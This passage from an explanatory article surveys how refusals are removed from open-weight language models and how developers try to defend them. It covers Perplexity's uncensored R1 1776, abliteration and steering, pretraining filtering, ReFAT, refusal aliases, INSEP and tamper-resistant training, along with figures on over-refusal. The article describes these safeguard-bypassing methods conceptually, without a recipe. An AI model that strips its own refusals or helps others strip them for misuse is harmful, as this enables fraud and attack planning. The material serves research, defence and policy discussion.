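The same article gives Perplexity's results on 1,000 prompts about sensitive subjects. The original R1 censored about 85% of them and R1 1776 none, compared with about 73% for DeepSeek-V3 and 5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on three of four general benchmarks changed by a few tenths of a point, and the score on a mathematics competition fell from 80.96 to 79.8. eWeek gives the example of a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776's answer covered the financial risks, including possible Chinese export bans.

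These are the company's own figures, and its judges rated only whether responses were evasive or censored, so a fluent but made-up answer would pass. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* independently tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 and found that it refused to explain Tiananmen only when its weights were rounded to 8 bits. The rounded model refused ten groups of topics, none of which the 16-bit model refused. The problem was gone from Perplexity's public service by 8 April 2025.

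Rounding could restore old refusals if fine-tuning had changed many weights only slightly. For example, if fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and the 8-bit format allows only multiples of 0.05, rounding returns the weight to 0.50. The researchers did not test whether this happened in R1 1776, but the case shows that a change to the weights can be less permanent than it seems.

It is also hard to tell which facts R1 1776 recovered from pretraining and which it learned in fine-tuning, because Perplexity's 40,000 training answers contained facts about the topics it then tested the model on. R1 had probably learned the main facts about Tiananmen in pretraining, but a correct answer about a little-known event could come from either stage. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model only on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

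Another open question is whether R1 1776 lost other refusals. Perplexity trained it to answer prompts that the original model would mostly have refused or evaded. In *Safety Offset Learning*, harmless data of this kind weakened safety refusals most. Perplexity's download page, *R1 1776*, describes tests of censorship, mathematics and reasoning, but none of harmful requests. The 8-bit model still refused requests about fraud, weapons and violence, but it had also regained its political refusals, so it is weak evidence about the 16-bit model.

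### When the model never learned the fact

Steering can only help if the fact is in the weights, and a developer can keep it out by filtering the pretraining corpus. In the earlier formula for the share of correct answers, $c=(1-r)k$, a model that never learned any of the answers has $k=0$. Lowering its refusal rate $r$ from 95% to 5% leaves the share of correct answers at 0 and can raise the share of wrong answers from 5% to 95%.

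O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons, using public questions about harmless related subjects as a stand-in. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models then scored at about the level of chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their scores on other subjects showed no clear loss. The researchers used separate ratings because a multiple-choice test can be misleading, as always choosing the longest of four answers on the original test gives 46% correct.

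The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Undoing Llama 2's refusals took only six steps because that model just had to stop refusing, whereas the filtered models had to learn biology. Fine-tuning can eventually teach them this, but O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than 200,000 US dollars.

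They also altered the models' activations to elicit correct answers, a method close to steering. This did not work on the filtered models when the models rated each answer separately. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the models became better at guessing. None of the models had been trained as a chat assistant, so the experiment tests missing knowledge, not refusals.

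A filtered model can still use facts in its prompt. The models in the study did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A model with no training text on June 1989 could probably summarise a newspaper report from that month. If the developer had also trained the model to refuse the subject, steering might make it discuss the report, but steering would not supply facts that the report left out.

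Filtering out a historical event could be difficult. References to Tiananmen appear in biographies, travel guides and histories of other countries, so a filter would have to catch passing mentions or discard much useful text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models can infer facts from pieces scattered across their training data, and a report that one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A historical event is neither a broad domain nor a behaviour, and filtering results from biology may not carry over to it.

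A more precise filter removes single tokens instead of whole documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that this preserves more of the knowledge that developers want to keep and works better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that the trend could reverse beyond the tested sizes of about 7 billion parameters, because a very capable model might learn from the few passages a filter misses.

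O'Brien and colleagues found that adding false text to the corpus did less than removing true text. Mixing invented biology into the last stage of pretraining had no convincing benefit over filtering alone. They suspect that the documents, which were each written separately, did not form a coherent false account. Official versions of history are more consistent and appear many times, so they could be more effective. But Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 can produce many of the facts that official accounts omit, which suggests that their developers did not filter those facts out thoroughly.

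### The four methods compared

| Method | What changes | Data needed | Does it reverse? | Can it add knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations while the model runs | Prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers | Yes, when switched off | No |
| Permanent editing | Selected weights | The same prompts as for steering | Only with the original weights or another edit | No |
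| Fine-tuning | Potentially all the weights | Prompts with the desired responses, from ten to tens of thousands | Only with the original weights or more training, though rounding may undo part of it | Yes |
| Filtering | The corpus, and so everything the model learns from it | A way to recognise text on the subject, and a new pretraining run | Only by teaching the missing facts later | No, it withholds knowledge |

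Steering and permanent editing are better than fine-tuning for finding out what a model already knows, because they cannot supply the answer. They may also harm its writing less. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction, which requires no training, preserved the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions better than fine-tuning did. That comparison did not cover censored history, where removing the direction can make a model confuse one event with another. Fine-tuning on correct answers could fix such an error, but the corrected answer would not be evidence of what the original model had learned.

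## Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

Developers can make refusals more resistant to a particular method of removal, but the same defence often fails against other methods. Someone who has the weights can edit them, fine-tune them, steer the activations or supply the opening of a response, and can keep trying until something works. A defence also has to keep the model useful, since breaking the model so that it produces only gibberish would prevent it from complying with harmful requests too. The studies of defences deal with harmful requests, so any claim about whether the same methods would protect political refusals is largely inference.

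### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suggest that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and formulaic. If nearly every refusal begins with "I cannot", a model can produce them all from one concentrated signal. To spread this signal over many directions, they trained three small models on longer refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, each time giving a neutral overview of the subject, refusing, and briefly explaining why. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

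The experimenters then computed new refusal directions from each trained model and permanently removed the one that reduced refusals most while keeping at least 70% of responses coherent. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after removal, and the effect of the training itself on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Refusals, original model | Refusals, trained model | MMLU, original → trained |
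|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 47.5 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.6 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 60.9 → 59.6 |

The training itself did little damage, but removing the refusal direction afterwards harmed the trained model more than it harmed the original. With the direction removed, the trained Llama model's MMLU score fell to 41.8 and about 11% of its responses became incoherent, whereas the original model stayed fully coherent.

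However, the judge labelled responses only as safe or unsafe, so a response that gave the neutral overview but left out the refusal could have counted as a refusal. The comparison with the original models also doesn't show whether the improvement came from the longer refusals or just from the extra training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary refusals, and ablation still bypassed refusal for 73.3% of harmful requests, down from 90.4%. This suggests that extra training alone is not enough, although the two studies used different data and tests.

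### Training with the refusal direction removed

Another defence removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. In the earlier example, a model refuses whenever the sum of two components exceeds 1. If training keeps setting the first component to 0, the model can refuse only by raising the second above 1, so ablating the first direction later will not stop the refusal.

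Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version of this method ReFAT. The refusal direction can move as the weights change, so they recomputed it every four training steps. They then tested the models on 400 harmful requests while ablating the direction. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful response.

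| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points. Mistral's answer rate on harmless requests that look harmful fell by 4 points, and the other two models' rates hardly changed.

ReFAT also made the models more resistant to most prompts written to bypass refusals. Yu and colleagues found that such prompts push activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the missing component largely stops them from working. Some prompts still succeeded by making the model reply in Italian or in slang, perhaps because the instructions used to compute the direction contained little of either.

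Xie and colleagues instead computed one direction at the start and ablated it at random layers and tokens. To address shallow alignment, they also trained the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The success rate of ablation fell from 92.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 78.9% to 0% for Gemma 7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 3's scores also fell, by 3 points in school mathematics and from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 in conversation.

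This training also increases over-refusal. The Llama 3 model refused 20% of harmless test prompts when the experimenters never ablated the direction in training, 28.5% when they ablated it half the time, and 49.5% when they always did.

The two studies report different results from recomputing the direction. When Xie and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report for the same model. Xie and colleagues found the recomputed directions unstable. The studies also used different training data and test prompts, so it is hard to say which difference explains the gap in success rates.

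### Making the direction harder to find

Developers can try to make the refusal direction harder to estimate, because ablating it requires an estimate. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits the weights so that layers write a weak random vector, or alias, in place of the refusal signal. A second edit makes later layers respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. After ablation, Llama 3 8B had a refusal score of 7.85 with this protection and 5.69 without it, where a higher score means the model is more inclined to refuse. Gemma 2 9B scored −1.31 with protection and −16.01 without it, so even the protected Gemma was inclined to comply. The protection also lowered Gemma's accuracy in school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%.

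Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a study from the bank JPMorgan Chase, train the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means. Let $p$ be an activation's component along that direction. They measure how well it separates harmful prompts $H$ from harmless prompts $S$ by

$$d=\frac{\big(\bar p_H-\bar p_S\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_H(p)+\mathrm{Var}_S(p)}.$$

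If the two averages are 6.4 and 1.4 and both variances are 1, then $d = 25/2 = 12.5$. If training brings the averages to 4.2 and 3.6, $d$ falls to 0.18. The direction someone computes from such a model then depends largely on which prompts they choose.

The training also preserves the model's refusals and its ordinary answers, so the model must still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones by something other than their average activations. For example, one entry of the activation could be 3 for half of the harmful prompts, −3 for the other half, and 0 for harmless prompts. The average is 0 in both groups, but the model can still recognise a harmful prompt by the size of the entry. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after ablation was 0.05 with this defence and 0.80 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The MMLU score did not change noticeably.

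Truong points out that developers must protect a model before they first release it, because anyone with the original weights can use those instead. This also applies to the other defences, so none of them can protect models that people have already downloaded.

### Training against fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, aim to resist fine-tuning. Their training procedure simulates an attack by fine-tuning the current model for 64 steps and measures how unsafe the result is. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attack will do less harm. With $\theta$ for the weights, the procedure minimises

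$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{ability}}(\theta),$$

where the first term averages over several simulated attacks and the second penalises loss of ordinary ability. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

The main test concerned knowledge rather than refusals. The experimenters first suppressed Llama 3 8B's knowledge in three areas related to weapons and cyberattacks, then tried to restore it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. In biosecurity, the original model answered 70.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. After the attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method. The protection also substantially reduced accuracy on other subjects, by 10.6 points on average across the three areas.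 Some attacks that train only a small number of added weights remained more effective.

The results for refusals were much weaker. After five kinds of fine-tuning, prompts designed to bypass refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The 63.9% comes from the study's table, while its text gives 61.7%. The conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. As with filtering the pretraining corpus, it seems easier to keep knowledge from returning than to keep a refusal in place.

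### How the defences fared when others tested them

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) draws on several case studies to warn against relying too heavily on existing defences against fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models with such defences using well-known attacks that require no fine-tuning. The success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three sets of harmful requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that tests limited to fine-tuning are incomplete, since people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

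Brugere and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing six earlier defences and their own on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edited the model's weights, and the fifth supplied the opening of its response. Their overall score falls if a model becomes harmful, incoherent, evasive, overcautious or less knowledgeable. The table gives this score for four cases, with more detail for Qwen2.5-7B. The average for Truong's method covers only seven models.

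| Defence | Average overall score | Harm after ablation (Qwen2.5-7B) | Coherent responses (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.80 | 99% |
| INSEP | 0.80 | 0.05 | 100% |
| ReFAT | 0.39 | 0.73 | 99% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.38 | 0.04 | 54% |

Each of the six earlier defences scored lower than no defence on at least one of the eight models, and ReFAT did so on five. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT barely reduced the harm after ablation. Truong's method reduced it most, but nearly half of the responses were incoherent, which a test that measured only harm would miss. In one case, a model protected by this method answered a harmless question about a prank document by repeating "document number 001".

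Researchers who compare their own method with others may run the others under worse conditions. Brugere and colleagues used the published default settings, and tuning improved most of the methods they tried it on, by up to 0.32 points. Most of the attack prompts also came from the same public collections used to train INSEP. Brugere and colleagues did not search for a new refusal direction directly on the protected model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary ones. The comparison left out longer refusals, the method of Xie and colleagues, and tamper-resistant training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the original results for those.

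INSEP gave almost no protection against fine-tuning. After 100 fine-tuning steps on Llama 3.2 1B, the harm score was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it, and the other six defences did about as badly. The test used only one small model, but the result is consistent with the modest result for refusals in Tamirisa and colleagues' study. A developer can probably make ablation harder, but anyone able to fine-tune the model can still remove most refusals.

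### The spread of modified models

The model-hosting site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report carried by WXXI News. NCITE, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, says they outnumber models that lost their refusals in other ways. Abliteration is common partly because free software now automates it. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it.

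The number of listings is a poor measure of use. One model can appear in several versions, and some may have hardly any users. People can run the models offline, so neither the developer nor the host can see their prompts.

Customers can now use such models without downloading them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, summarizing a September 2026 TechCrunch report, describes a company that offers modified open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser or an API. The company markets the service for testing security and simulating attacks.

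### The arguments over access

Security testers need to reproduce what an attacker might do, and an ordinary assistant may refuse to help. A co-founder of Abliteration.ai says defenders should be able to "move as fast as possible". Schwartz also sees legitimate uses for models without refusals in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE says police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. But security testing doesn't always require a model without refusals. According to SC Media, some security firms find uncensored models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

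Removing refusals also helps researchers such as Casademunt and colleagues, who used publicly available abliterated models to study censorship. For readers, removing refusals can give access to public information that the developer suppressed, such as what happened in June 1989.

Yu and colleagues warn that developers could misuse their method, which ablates the refusal direction during training, to suppress content "regardless of its harmfulness". For example, a developer could ablate the political refusal direction while training a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen. If this worked as well as it did for harmful requests in their study, steering would recover much less of the suppressed content. Longer refusals that include a neutral overview of the topic would suit a censor less well, because an honest overview of the protests would already contain part of the answer.

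Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He also compares a language model to a search engine, which criminals can use too.

The argument against wider access is that removing refusals also makes serious misuse easier. The NPR report describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was recommended Heretic. These cases show interest in misuse but not how much the models helped. Hunter is more worried that a model will encourage an isolated person who is already considering violence, which a list of search results would not do.

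The risk also depends on what the models can do. WXXI News reports that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open-weight models are less than a year behind the most capable closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could therefore soon be available in an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

Much of the disagreement is about what a model adds to information that people can already find. For someone asking about a well-documented massacre, it adds convenience and perhaps a way around censorship. For someone planning a complex attack, it could adapt its advice to their situation and correct mistakes, which makes it less comparable to a search engine. The same abliterated model can serve both purposes, because most public versions remove refusals in general. Steering that removes only political refusals could help separate the two, but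 so far it has worked well on only one large model.

### Controls on the model, on hosting and on use

A developer has the most control before release. It can filter the pretraining corpus, add one of the defences above, or decide not to publish the weights. It can also test how the model behaves with its refusals removed, which matters more than the refusal rate if people will remove them. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were testing this comprehensively. Meta, for example, generally did not publish quantitative estimates of its Llama models' dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends evaluating the potential for harm before release.

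Legal liability could give developers a reason to take such precautions. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that existing tort law requires reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so a developer might be liable if criminals can easily adapt its model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards* notes that policymakers are looking for ways to hold developers liable. Unreliable tests would then be a serious problem, because a developer could cite as evidence of care a safeguard that had never faced a competent attack.

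After release, hosting platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes", according to the international report. It is unclear whether this covers a general model without refusals, since its maker may have wanted help with fraud or answers about history. Removing every abliterated model would also affect researchers. Copies would remain on people's computers, and Weidmann is already preparing to keep his software available if platforms take such models down, so restrictions would mainly stop people unwilling to look elsewhere.

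A company that sells hosted access to modified models makes them easier to use, but it can also monitor requests and block customers. Abliteration.ai lets customers add their own moderation and says it is working on preventing violence. SC Media reports that the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

When someone runs a model privately, authorities can still prosecute fraud or the planning of an attack, but usually only after they discover it by other means.

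In late April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easy the software was to get, and warned that people could use it to build weapons of mass destruction.
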